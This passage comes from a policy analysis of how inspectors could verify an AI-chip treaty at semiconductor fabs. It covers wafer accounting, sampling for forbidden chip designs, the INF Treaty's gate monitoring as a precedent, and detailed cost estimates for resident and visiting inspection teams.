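Scanners are the easiest to check, because a visiting inspector can read their serial numbers and compare them with ASML's records. On the figures above, a single scanner could print about 5,600 wafers a month, but only inside a complete fab with hundreds of other machines. A cheat would need a long time to build such a fab, so counting the scanners every few months should be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* notes, however, that if a treaty lowers its threshold far enough, a cheat would need only a smaller and simpler fab, which would be easier to build in secret. Tracking the machines would then matter more.

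Wafer starts resemble a plutonium balance without the measurement error:

wafers in process at the start + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped = wafers in process at the end

All five are whole numbers. The formula that gave Rokkasho a longest useful balance period of 11 days would give a 100,000-wafer site nearly 12 years, even if the counts were wrong by one wafer in 10,000. Scrap is a small weakness, because an operator could report good wafers as broken. Inspectors could fix this by requiring the operator to keep broken wafers until someone had counted them.

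It is harder to determine what chips the wafers carry. Switching a line from phone processors to AI processors does not change the building. Even a change of process generation is easy to miss. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre work, which reuses 85 to 90 per cent of the machines.

Inspectors do have some simple clues. Every design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates whose image a scanner projects onto the wafer, so a record of which mask printed which wafer would show what the fab made. Another clue is the size of the dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies but about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, a typical size for a phone processor, and the difference is visible without a microscope. Size is not conclusive, because some processors for ordinary servers and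 games are also large, and a designer could split an AI processor into several small dies.

### How long a dangerous number of chips takes to make

To see what a dangerous number of AI chips would mean for an inspector, take 100,000 accelerators, each containing two dies:

wafers = accelerators × dies per accelerator ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Yield is the share of dies that work. With 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 70 per cent, each wafer provides 42 working dies, so 200,000 working dies require about 4,760 wafers. A site starting 100,000 wafers a month would make these in about 34 hours.

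The figure of 60 dies follows from geometry. A standard EUV scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the result is roughly 82 − 23, or 59.6 dies. Yield is harder to estimate because chipmakers rarely publish it. TSMC has said that its 2-nanometre yield is improving faster than its 3-nanometre yield did, but that statement doesn't include a figure an inspector could use. The table therefore uses a range of assumptions, and reported capacities instead of the round figure of 100,000.

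| Case | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | Hours of output |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wafers a month, 60 dies, 70% yield | 4,760 | 34 |
| Same site, 40% yield | 8,330 | 60 |
| Same site, dies of 500 mm² | 2,550 | 18 |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre lines at 180,000 a month | 4,760 | 19 |
| Intel's Fab 52 at 40,000 a month | 4,760 | 86 |

Rokkasho would need nine hours to separate 8 kilograms of plutonium. The illustrative fab takes almost four times as long to make enough accelerators to worry governments, but about half as long as the older plant at Tokai would need to separate the same amount of plutonium. The comparison depends heavily on how many accelerators would worry governments. If the number were 10,000, the fab would need less than four hours, and if it were a million, two weeks.

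These hours overstate how quickly a cheat could act, because they describe output from a line that is already running. A new batch takes about three months to pass through the fab, and ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives up to six months for turning a wafer into finished chips. The dies must then be packaged with memory and installed in a data centre. An inspector who visits monthly would probably have two or three chances to find a forbidden batch while it was still in the fab.

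### Hiding good chips among the rejects

A chipmaker could cheat by understating its yield, which resembles the "diversion into MUF" that worries plutonium inspectors. Suppose that 75 per cent of a fab's dies work but the operator declares 70 per cent. On a wafer of 60 dies, the operator can keep three good ones off the books, and the wafer count would still balance. The fab would accumulate 200,000 hidden dies after printing 66,700 wafers, which would take 20 days if the whole site made AI chips, or 80 days if they took up a quarter of its output.

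If inspectors had to estimate the number of good dies, and could do so only to within 1 per cent, their longest useful balance period would shrink from years to about 43 days. They would then face a milder form of Rokkasho's statistical problem.

But rejected dies can be counted, unlike plutonium stuck in a pipe. In the example, the operator would declare 18 rejects per wafer but have only 15. Inspectors could ask the operator to keep the rejects, then count them and retest a random sample in case some work. This is harder if the maker sells partly faulty dies as lower-grade products, as is common with large processors, because the records must then cover each grade.

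Inspectors may also have to work outside the fab. Wafers usually leave the fab whole, and another plant cuts them up and packages the dies. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware. The largest bare dies weigh about 1.5 grams and fit in a pocket, while a whole wafer is as wide as a dinner plate and breaks easily. Packaging plants are therefore more exposed to petty theft than fabs, and inspecting only the fab would miss the easier target.

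### A laboratory for chips

In a fab's counterpart to the Rokkasho laboratory, inspectors would examine sampled wafers to see whether they carry the design the operator declared.

The sampling is easy to plan. A 100,000-wafer site finishes 1.2 million wafers a year, and 4,760 forbidden ones would be 0.4 per cent of them. If inspectors choose wafers at random, the chance of finding at least one forbidden wafer is:

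chance = 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

Here n is the number of wafers inspectors examine. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, they would need to examine about 750 wafers a year, or two a day. That is about twice the 350 samples planned for the Rokkasho laboratory, but each examination could be much simpler. Sampling also gives inspectors a calculable probability of detection, which Rokkasho's cameras and surprise visits do not. The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every forbidden design it sees, and that forbidden wafers leave by the declared route with the rest. If the laboratory recognised only half of the forbidden wafers it examined, inspectors would need to examine 1,500 wafers a year.

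Most examinations could start with a photograph, which software would use to compare the size and layout of the dies with the declared design. If the photograph was inconclusive, the laboratory could use an electron microscope. ASML sells an inspection machine with 25 electron beams that maps defects across a whole wafer and can reveal problems up to a month and a half before the electrical tests at the end of the line. Fabs buy such machines to find faults, but the same images could show that a half-finished wafer carries the wrong design.

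Specialists could take apart a few finished chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors estimate a chip's performance from its design files or such a teardown, because a treaty might restrict the performance of chips as well as their number. A teardown destroys the die, but even taking one die from each of the 750 wafers would destroy only about one in 100,000 of the fab's dies.

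Silicon is neither radioactive nor perishable, so the technical reasons for Rokkasho's on-site laboratory mostly don't apply to a fab, and samples could go to a central laboratory by ordinary courier. The main reason to keep the work on site would be secrecy. Detailed images of a new processor are very valuable to its designer's competitors, and the designer is usually a customer of the fab who never agreed to an inspection. Customers might accept only a sealed room at the fab, from which inspectors could take a result but no images. Routine photography there would need few staff, and visiting specialists could do the teardowns.

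### Periodic visits

Monthly visits would work well for checking scanners and wafer starts. Each wafer takes three months to make, so a site that starts 100,000 wafers a month would hold about 300,000 at any moment, in some 12,000 carriers of 25. If someone had emptied 190 carriers, which hold enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, inspectors who opened 190 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty.

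The weakness of monthly visits is that 100,000 finished wafers, enough for 21 dangerous amounts, would leave the site between one visit and the next. An inspector could check the paperwork afterwards, but would have to find the wafers, or the chips cut from them, to confirm what they were.

Visits would therefore work only if someone else tracked the chips after they left the fab. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking every restricted chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled data centre, and halting production at any fab that cannot be tracked. The evidence would then still be available at the next visit. But this would be a much larger undertaking than inspecting fabs, and it would miss any chip the operator never declared.

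### Guarding only the exits

Arms control offers a precedent for a resident team that never enters the factory. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of short and intermediate range. Each could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how they could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, with 24 Americans at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah.

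Votkinsk posed the same problem a fab would, because the plant lawfully made something that resembled the forbidden product. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railway cars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres (2.87 metres against 3.07).

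The Americans could weigh and measure any railway car large enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging system to see the length and diameter of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have the Soviets open its canister. The threat of a random opening made it risky to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. At the Magna plant, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile, Soviet inspectors examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

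The same method is attractive for a fab because it would keep inspectors out of the cleanroom and away from most trade secrets. Trade secrets limit all three options, but they limit this one least. The flow of finished wafers is also manageable, since at 100,000 wafers a month, one carrier of 25 would leave about every 11 minutes. The 750 random samples a year would serve the same purpose as the eight canister openings.

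The main difficulty is that wafers are small enough to fit in almost any vehicle, whereas inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too short for a missile. The 4,760 wafers in the example would weigh about 600 kilograms without their carriers, and a cheat could divide them among many trips. Guards would have to search waste skips, returned machine parts and delivery vans, as well as the declared shipments. Inspectors could use X-rays to find wafers hidden in a load, but would learn little about the wafers' design.

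The INF arrangement also depended on diplomacy well after it began. The two governments did not sign a memorandum on the gates' equipment and procedures until December 1989, a year and a half after the treaty took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One of the arrangement's provisions would suit fabs. After the second year, inspectors would have to leave both plants if the Soviets had gone 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one, and could return if assembly resumed. A fab that stopped making large processors could have the same right, so the inspectorate would not have to pay for a team it no longer needed there.

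### Living at the fab

Inspectors with access inside the fab could question a change in production on the day it happened. They could examine a partly processed batch, ask why a mask had left storage, and visit a scanner without notice. They would also see construction as it happened. TSMC is building or converting nine phases a year, up from an average of four, so a drawing that was correct at one annual visit could be badly out of date by the next.

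Papers on verifying AI treaties mostly leave open whether a fab needs resident inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind, and suggests continuous monitoring as an option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines inspectors and cameras with inventory audits and employee interviews. Interviews are useful because a fab's engineers would know if it was making an undeclared chip, though few would talk freely if their employer or government was behind it.

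*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the most detailed list of measures, as a hypothetical design rather than a recommendation. For advanced fabs, the list includes reports on chips and chip-making machines, searches for undeclared machines, checks of the building against its drawings, instruments on the production line and continuous monitoring of the gates. These measures combine most of the Rokkasho system with the gate monitoring used at Votkinsk. The paper describes examining finished chips as preferable to examining the machines that make them, because examining the machines might be harder, more disruptive and more likely to reveal secrets.

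*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections of fabs are possible with present technology, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The second objection applies to visits, but Rokkasho's instruments and the guards at Votkinsk were both designed to provide continuous monitoring. The real constraint is the number of people. Each round-the-clock post needs about five inspectors, so a team of 30 could fill six posts.

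A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires continuous on-site verification at data centres, but would let more sensitive sites have more automatic equipment and fewer foreign inspectors. That compromise would suit a fab even better than a data centre, because the fab's records already contain much of what inspectors need to know.

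On this evidence, inspectors can verify a megafab's accounts without the full Rokkasho model. Counting wafers removes the measurement problem, and production takes long enough that visiting inspectors have several chances to see each wafer. They do need continuous monitoring where wafers leave the plant, because a month's output could disappear between visits. The best arrangement for a treaty that limits AI chips is probably a small resident team at the gates, a room for examining samples, and monthly cleanroom visits by a larger team.

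Two things would change that answer. If a reliable system tracked chips through packaging to the data centre, the inspectorate could replace the guards with cameras and seals. If the treaty banned AI chips altogether but let the fab keep making other products, even a few hundred wafers might matter, and inspectors would have a much stronger case for living on site with access to the production line.

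### Fitting instruments into a running fab

Nearly all the fabs that a treaty would cover first are already running. Retrofitting them should be easier than it was at Tokai, because people enter a cleanroom every day and could add cables and cameras. The obstacles are dust, vibration and lost production. Fabs run day and night, and the operator may have to retest a sensitive machine after a new device is installed near it.

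The most useful retrofit would need little new hardware. Scanners already record what they print, and an authenticated copy of those records would be the fab's version of solution monitoring. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month should produce 2 million passes. A hidden batch of 4,760 wafers would add about 95,000, or nearly 5 per cent. To conceal it, an operator would have to falsify the scanner records, mask records, carrier movements and gate count so that they all agreed.

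Authenticating the records would be as troublesome as it was at Rokkasho, because they come from the operator's machines and pass through its network. ASML regularly upgrades scanners inside its customers' fabs, and in 2025 it brought many of them up to the full speed of 220 wafers an hour. A future upgrade could include a sealed unit that signs each record before it leaves the machine. The inspectorate would then depend on ASML, whose largest customers are the firms under inspection, so outside experts would have to test the unit.

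TSMC's central control system lets several fabs run as one, with the same process instructions and machine settings, so inspectors might be able to connect to it once and follow production at every site. But the system also lets TSMC move production between fabs quickly, so a team that saw only one site would need figures from the others to tell a transfer from a fall in output.

Preparing for inspections is cheapest in new buildings. In 2026, TSMC was building two further phases in Arizona and the first phase of Fab 25 at Taichung. An inspectorate could ask now for cable routes, a room near the exit and a standard format for scanner records, before anyone has agreed on a treaty. As experience at Rokkasho showed, it would have to know exactly what it wanted before the builders signed their contracts.

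## Costing resident inspection of megafabs

The yearly cost of inspecting a chip factory has four parts: the inspectors, their instruments, the analysis of samples, and support from headquarters. For one site:

annual cost = (posts × 1,095 ÷ field days per inspector) × full cost per inspector + instruments ÷ years of life + sample analysis + headquarters support

Staffing one inspection post around the clock takes 1,095 person-days a year. No inspectorate has worked in a fab, so some inputs to this estimate come from the IAEA's accounts and others are assumptions. The estimate uses an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro, as the IAEA's 2026 budget does.

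### The inputs

The IAEA spent €397.0 million on salaries and benefits in 2024, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). It had 2,697 people in the United Nations pension fund at the end of 2023, so the average cost was about €147,000 per person, including clerks but not travel. The three divisions that carry out inspections have a budget of €68.6 million for 2026, and an IAEA brochure puts the core group of inspectors at more than 275. Dividing the budget by 275 gives about €250,000 per inspector, which includes supervisors, assistants and travel. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center spends $187,500 per employee on all its work, which is between the two IAEA figures.

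The number of field days is less certain. According to an IAEA article, inspectors are on the road for around 100 days a year. But the IAEA counted 14,302 days in the field in 2023, which is only 52 for each of 275 inspectors. Some of the 275 may do mostly desk work, and time on the road may include training and meetings. Inspectors who live beside a plant could spend many more days in the field. The middle value of 180 days is the 220 that a full-time resident might work, minus 40 for training, reports and handovers. The high-cost case assumes that residents spend only 100 days in the field, the same as the article's figure for travelling inspectors.

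The upper price for instruments is €0.39 million per system, the estimate for J-MOX. Most fab instruments would be cameras and sealed recorders, which should cost less than plutonium detectors, so the middle value is €0.2 million. The IAEA depreciates inspection equipment over eight years, laboratory equipment over eleven, and computers over two to four. A recorder attached to a scanner is largely a computer, so the high-cost case assumes a four-year life.

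The price of examining a wafer is the weakest input to the estimate. The IAEA has €12.6 million for laboratory analysis in 2026, and it collected 565 nuclear samples and 600 environmental samples in 2023, which works out to roughly €10,800 per sample. Photographing a wafer should be far cheaper than analysing plutonium. If a wafer laboratory cost as much as Rokkasho's, an estimated $3.75 million a year, each of the 750 wafers that inspectors would need to examine would cost €5,000. The lower prices in the table are assumptions for a central laboratory that serves many fabs.

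Headquarters support covers data analysis, computer systems, planning, management and repairs. Excluding its instrument and laboratory programmes, the IAEA budgets €60.1 million for this work in 2026, which is 88 cents for every euro that goes to the inspection divisions. One more site would add less support cost per euro of inspection, because the agency would not need a second training department.

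| Input | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost per inspector | €150,000 | €200,000 | €250,000 |
| Field days a year, resident inspector | 220 | 180 | 100 |
| Field days a year, travelling inspector | 100 | 75 | 52 |
| Price per instrument | €0.1 million | €0.2 million | €0.39 million |
| Life of instruments | 8 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Examining a wafer, on-site laboratory | €2,000 | €5,000 | €10,800 |
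| Examining a wafer, central laboratory | €500 | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| Support, as a share of inspectors' cost | 25% | 50% | 88% |

### Three arrangements at one site

Take a site with 50 EUV scanners that starts 100,000 wafers a month. In a full residence on the Rokkasho model, inspectors fill two to three posts around the clock and have their own laboratory. They use 70 instruments, one for each scanner and 20 for the exits, stores and mask room. With the middle inputs and two and a half posts, close to the legal ceiling at Rokkasho, the steps are:

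inspectors = 2.5 × 1,095 ÷ 180 = 15.2

cost of inspectors = 15.2 × €200,000 = €3.04 million

instruments = 70 × €0.2 million ÷ 8 = €1.75 million

sample analysis = 750 × €5,000 = €3.75 million

support = 50% × €3.04 million = €1.52 million

total = €10.1 million a year

A smaller team could work only in the daytime and rely on the same 70 instruments at night. Keeping one inspector on site each day would take 365 field days a year, two would take 730, and three would take 1,095. A central laboratory would examine the samples.

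The cheapest arrangement is a monthly visit. The middle case assumes five people for a week, including travel, or 35 field days per visit. The low case assumes 20 field days and the high case 70. According to the IAEA, a stocktaking at a large nuclear plant can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. With all 10 inspectors, that is 70 to 140 field days, so the high case matches the low end of the IAEA's heaviest visits. The visiting inspectors would use ten instruments and send their samples to the central laboratory.

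The table shows every step, with money in millions of euros a year.

| Arrangement | Field days | Inspectors | Their cost | Instruments | Samples | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full residence, low | 2,190 | 10.0 | 1.49 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| Full residence, middle | 2,738 | 15.2 | 3.04 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 1.52 | 10.1 |
| Full residence, high | 3,285 | 32.9 | 8.21 | 6.83 | 8.10 | 7.23 | 30.4 |
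| Daytime team, low | 365 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Daytime team, middle | 730 | 4.1 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 4.5 |
| Daytime team, high | 1,095 | 11.0 | 2.74 | 6.83 | 3.75 | 2.41 | 15.7 |
| Monthly visits, low | 240 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Monthly visits, middle | 420 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| Monthly visits, high | 840 | 16.2 | 4.04 | 0.98 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 12.3 |

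The low and high totals assume that every input is at its extreme at once, which is unlikely. The middle figure for a full residence is credible because it is similar to the cost of nuclear inspections. It lies between the €7 million and €16 million estimated for inspecting Rokkasho at full operation, and is slightly below the €12.8 million of regular funds that the IAEA plans to spend on verification in Iran in 2026.

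The arrangement that suits a fab best, with guards at the gates and a monthly visit to the cleanroom, falls between a daytime team and a full residence. It would cost about €5.5 million a year, which covers one round-the-clock post at the gates, 20 instruments, the visits and the samples. If searching vehicles took two people on every shift, the cost would be €7.3 million a year.

### Which input matters most

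The next table changes one input at a time for the full residence and leaves the rest at their middle values.

| Input changed | Range | Total, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of examining a wafer | €2,000 to €10,800 | 7.8 to 14.4 |
| Field days per resident | 220 to 100 | 9.2 to 13.7 |
| Price per instrument | €0.1 million to €0.39 million | 9.2 to 11.7 |
| Cost per inspector | €150,000 to €250,000 | 8.9 to 11.2 |
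| Headquarters support | 25% to 88% | 9.3 to 11.2 |
| Round-the-clock posts | 2 to 3 | 9.2 to 11.0 |
| Life of instruments | 8 to 4 years | 10.1 to 11.8 |

The cost of examining a wafer affects the total cost most, and it also has the widest range in the other two arrangements. It is the easiest to measure before any treaty exists. A government laboratory could buy a few hundred scrapped wafers, ask technicians to tell one design from another, and record how long they took.

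If chip designers would not let samples leave the fab, for reasons of commercial secrecy, the inspectorate would pay €5,000 to test each wafer on site instead of €2,000 at a central laboratory. That would add €2.25 million a year at each fab. Designers who object to a central laboratory could reasonably pay the difference.

Each post adds only €1.8 million a year, including support, so an inspectorate would save more by keeping its residents on site for most of the year than by cutting posts. If it staffed the same two and a half posts with people who flew in for 100 days each, it would need 27 inspectors instead of 15.

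### Large sites and small ones

A small fab has gates to guard too, so part of the cost does not depend on its size. Other costs grow with the number of scanners. Each scanner needs a recorder, and a larger output hides a forbidden batch better, so inspectors have to examine more wafers to find it. If the number of samples rises in proportion to output, the middle inputs give:

full residence = €5.06 million + €100,000 × scanners

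daytime team = €1.72 million + €55,000 × scanners

monthly visits = €1.93 million + €30,000 × scanners

These formulas use the same team size at every site, so they probably overstate the cost of visiting a small fab and understate it for a very large one. They still show how quickly the cost per scanner falls as fabs get larger.

| Scanners on site | Full residence | Per scanner | Daytime team | Per scanner |
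|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €6.1 million | €606,000 | €2.3 million | €227,000 |
| 50 | €10.1 million | €201,000 | €4.5 million | €89,000 |
| 120 | €17.1 million | €142,000 | €8.3 million | €69,000 |

Full resident inspection of five fabs with 10 scanners each would therefore cost €30 million a year, three times the cost of inspecting one fab with 50 scanners in the same way.

A square-root rule like the IAEA's ceiling, set to match the estimated cost at 50 scanners, would allow a daytime team €2.0 million at the small site (10 scanners) and €6.9 million at the large one (120 scanners). These amounts are 12 per cent and 17 per cent below the estimated costs. For a full residence, the rule would give 26 per cent too little at the small site and 9 per cent too little at the large one.

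The square-root rule thus estimates the total cost fairly well, although it allows too few laboratory samples at large sites. The site with 120 scanners would need about 1,800 samples a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 4,760 forbidden wafers. The rule would allow only 1,160, which would lower the chance to about 85 per cent. A treaty would do better to grant each site a fixed allowance plus an amount for each scanner. Negotiators could calculate both with formulas like the ones above, and the operator of a very large fab would gain no advantage from its size.

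### All the EUV sites together

By the end of 2026 there should be about 375 EUV scanners in the world, probably at fewer than 20 sites. The table uses 20 sites, which by itself makes its totals slightly too high. Each total is the fixed cost per site times 20, plus the cost per scanner times 375. The last four columns show the middle total divided by the IAEA's 2026 verification budget of €171.4 million, and by the budgets of purpose-built agencies of three assumed sizes.

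| Arrangement | Low, € million | Middle | High | Share of IAEA verification | €100 million agency | €200 million agency | €400 million agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full residence | 58 | 139 | 445 | 81% | 139% | 69% | 35% |
| Gate team and monthly visits | 36 | 91 | 322 | 53% | 91% | 46% | 23% |
| Daytime team | 19 | 55 | 207 | 32% | 55% | 27% | 14% |
| Monthly visits | 14 | 50 | 199 | 29% | 50% | 25% | 12% |

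The IAEA recorded €214.1 million in verification expenses in 2024, which exceeds its regular verification budget and includes work that governments paid for voluntarily. The shares in the fifth column would be 20% smaller if measured against that total.

An agency with €100 million a year could not afford full residence at every site. It could afford a gate team with monthly visits at each one, but would then have almost nothing left for data centres or for tracking chips after they leave the fab. With €200 million, it could pay for the gate teams and have more than half its budget left for other work. A new agency would also have no existing headquarters to support it, and if its support costs matched the IAEA's 88 per cent, full residence at 20 sites would cost another €23 million a year.

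Finding enough inspectors may be harder than funding them. Full residence at 20 sites would take about 300 inspectors, more than the IAEA's core group worldwide. Even posting two daytime inspectors at each site would take 14,600 field days a year, slightly more than the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2023. Most of the IAEA's sites need far less attention. In 2024 it made just over 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 places, an average of two or three at each.

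Equipment would be a similar strain. Fully instrumenting twenty sites would require 775 systems and cost €155 million. The property, equipment and software of the IAEA's whole verification programme had a book value of €133.7 million at the end of 2024, including €16.4 million added that year. At that rate, equipping the fabs would take more than nine years, and the first instruments would reach the end of their eight-year life before the last were bought.

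### When residence is cheaper than travel

A resident's day costs less than a traveller's because the resident spends more of the year at the plant. With the middle inputs, a field day costs €1,100 for a resident and €2,700 for a traveller. The number of visits at which the two cost the same is:

break-even visits = (resident field days × travelling days per inspector) ÷ (resident days per inspector × field days per visit)

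For a daytime team of two:

(730 × 75) ÷ (180 × 35) = 8.7 visits a year

The cost per inspector cancels out, so the break-even number of visits depends on how many days a year each travelling inspector spends in the field, not on salaries. It falls to 6 visits at the 52 days that the IAEA's totals imply, and rises to nearly 12 at 100 days. An inspectorate that plans to visit every month should therefore consider stationing two people at the site instead.

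This comparison assumes that the inspectorate would buy the same instruments for resident and visiting inspectors. The 60 extra instruments cost €1.5 million a year, more than the daytime team. If visiting inspectors could do without them, the break-even would rise to about 19 visits a year.

A single round-the-clock post costs as much as 13 visits, so guarding a gate permanently costs only slightly more than visiting monthly. Full residence requires two and a half posts, which cost as much as 33 visits, or 59 with the laboratory and instruments included. Five travelling inspectors could be on site or in transit every week of the year for less money. Only a need for night cover or immediate access to samples could justify full residence.

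The two arrangements also provide different coverage for the same money. Two residents can notice an unexpected change the day it happens, but they would struggle to open 190 wafer carriers quickly enough to assess the stock accurately. Five visitors could do so in a few days but would then be absent for three weeks.

Resident inspectors are more likely to be cheaper than visiting teams at larger sites, where each visit has more to check. Suppose a visit takes 35 field days at a site with 50 scanners, and that this time is proportional to the number of scanners. Monthly visits would then cost more than two daytime residents at any site with over 36 scanners, provided that both used the same instruments. If only the residents needed a recorder on every scanner, the break-even would be about 170 scanners, more than any site is likely to have today. Each extra scanner would then save €34,000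 of travelling inspectors' time but add €25,000 in instruments.

Travelling teams could also become cheaper. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency minimizes visits by combining several checks in one inspection and taking account of how close together plants are. A team that went straight from one Taiwanese fab to the next would save one journey. If travel takes two of the seven days, inspecting both fabs on one trip would take 60 field days instead of 70.

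The IAEA also relies on random inspections. Suppose a fab had a 50 per cent chance of a visit each month, or six visits a year on average. A forbidden batch takes three months to make, so the chance of at least one visit in that time would be 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. The inspectorate would save about €0.8 million a year at each site. However, the operator would have to admit inspectors at short notice, and no inspector would be at the gate to stop a batch that earlier visits had missed.

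### Small beside the cost of the fab

Fifty EUV scanners at about $200 million each cost about $10 billion, not counting the building or the hundreds of other machines. Ten years of full resident inspection would cost about 1 per cent of that $10 billion.

At 1.2 million wafers a year, full residence costs €8.40 a wafer, a daytime team €3.70 and monthly visits €2.90. The high estimate for full residence is €25 a wafer. Chipmakers keep their prices confidential, but if a finished wafer sold for $15,000, the site's revenue would be $18 billion a year, and full residence at €8.40 a wafer would cost 0.06 per cent of that.

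Disrupting production could cost the operator much more than the inspectors do. At the same assumed price, an hour of lost production would be worth about $2 million, so five lost hours would cost as much as a year of full residence. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to argue about where inspectors may go and when they may touch a scanner than about inspectors' salaries. A more expensive instrument might also be cheaper overall if a technician can install it during scheduled maintenance.

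### If operators and hosts pay

The exact cost split at Rokkasho is unpublished, but suppose an agency inspecting fabs followed the general pattern there and paid for all of its own inspectors and support, a quarter of the instruments and a tenth of the sample analysis.

| Arrangement | Full cost of one site | Agency's part | Agency's part at 20 sites | Share of IAEA verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
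| Full residence | €10.1 million | €5.4 million | €99 million | 58% |
| Gate team and monthly visits | €5.5 million | €3.8 million | €74 million | 43% |
| Daytime team | €4.5 million | €1.8 million | €30 million | 18% |
| Monthly visits | €3.4 million | €1.9 million | €36 million | 21% |

Monthly visits cost less in total than a daytime team, but the daytime team costs the agency less because the operator and host pay for most of the instruments that replace people. An agency short of money would therefore have a reason to prefer heavily instrumented sites, even where monthly visits would be adequate and cost less overall. It should compare total costs, including those paid by others, before choosing.

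A levy on wafers would keep each inspection team from depending on its own host for funding. Every operator could pay the same few euros per wafer into a common fund, and the agency could spend the money wherever it was needed. The IAEA has a small precedent for charging the parties it inspects. In its 2026 budget, it expects to recover €1.5 million under safeguards agreements, a little under 1 per cent of what it spends on verification.

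A levy would also be more dependable than government contributions. The EU expressed strong concern in its statement on the IAEA's 2025 accounts that €124.2 million of regular contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of that year's assessment. A year earlier the figure had been €48.8 million. An agency that only made visits could postpone some until the money arrived, but resident inspectors have contracts and homes near the plant, and a gap in continuous monitoring cannot be filled afterwards.

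### How the estimate could mislead

The first fab would probably cost much more to inspect than the twentieth. In the middle estimate, a site's instruments cost €14 million, but Rokkasho's may have cost as much as $190 million. If the first fab's instruments cost that much and lasted eight years, full residence there would cost €32 million a year, more than three times the middle estimate. Preparation would add to this. The IAEA's preparations for Rokkasho cost an estimated $16 million to $45 million, excluding equipment. If a treaty began with two fabs, the same sum would come to $8 million to $23 million per fab, compared with about $1 million to $2 million if it were spread over 20.

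Later sites should be cheaper to inspect, because fabs resemble one another much more than reprocessing plants do. They use scanners from the same supplier, so a recorder that works on one scanner should work on hundreds. This is a good reason to test the instruments at one willing fab before ordering 775 of them.

Delays would add costs that the formula leaves out. In 2026 the IAEA has €0.8 million, not counting equipment, for developing safeguards at J-MOX, which is still unfinished. A full resident team would cost €4.6 million a year in staff and support even if it had nothing to inspect. Most fabs are already running, so slow negotiations are a greater risk than slow construction. Settling the details of gate monitoring under the INF Treaty took a year and a half. If an agency hired full teams for 20 fabs and then waited that long for access, it would spend about €137 million before inspecting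 anything.

ASML plans to deliver around 80 standard scanners in 2027. Even if all of them went to existing sites, they would add €4.4 million a year to the cost of daytime teams and €8 million a year to the cost of full residences. The totals also exclude packaging plants and fabs that make advanced chips without EUV.

Finally, most of the inspectors would work in a few places. TSMC has about half of all EUV scanners, most of them in Taiwan. If half the worldwide cost of full residence fell there, inspections in Taiwan would cost about €69 million a year, more than five times what the IAEA plans to spend on verification in Iran. The inspectorate could save money by running several sites from one regional office, but its work would depend heavily on one government. Taiwan's status would also complicate the treaty, though not necessarily the inspections, because the IAEA already applies safeguards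 there and lists it separately from the states with agreements. If the host government and the fab operators also paid for most of the instruments and laboratories, a single dispute could interrupt both access and funding for about half of the world's EUV capacity.
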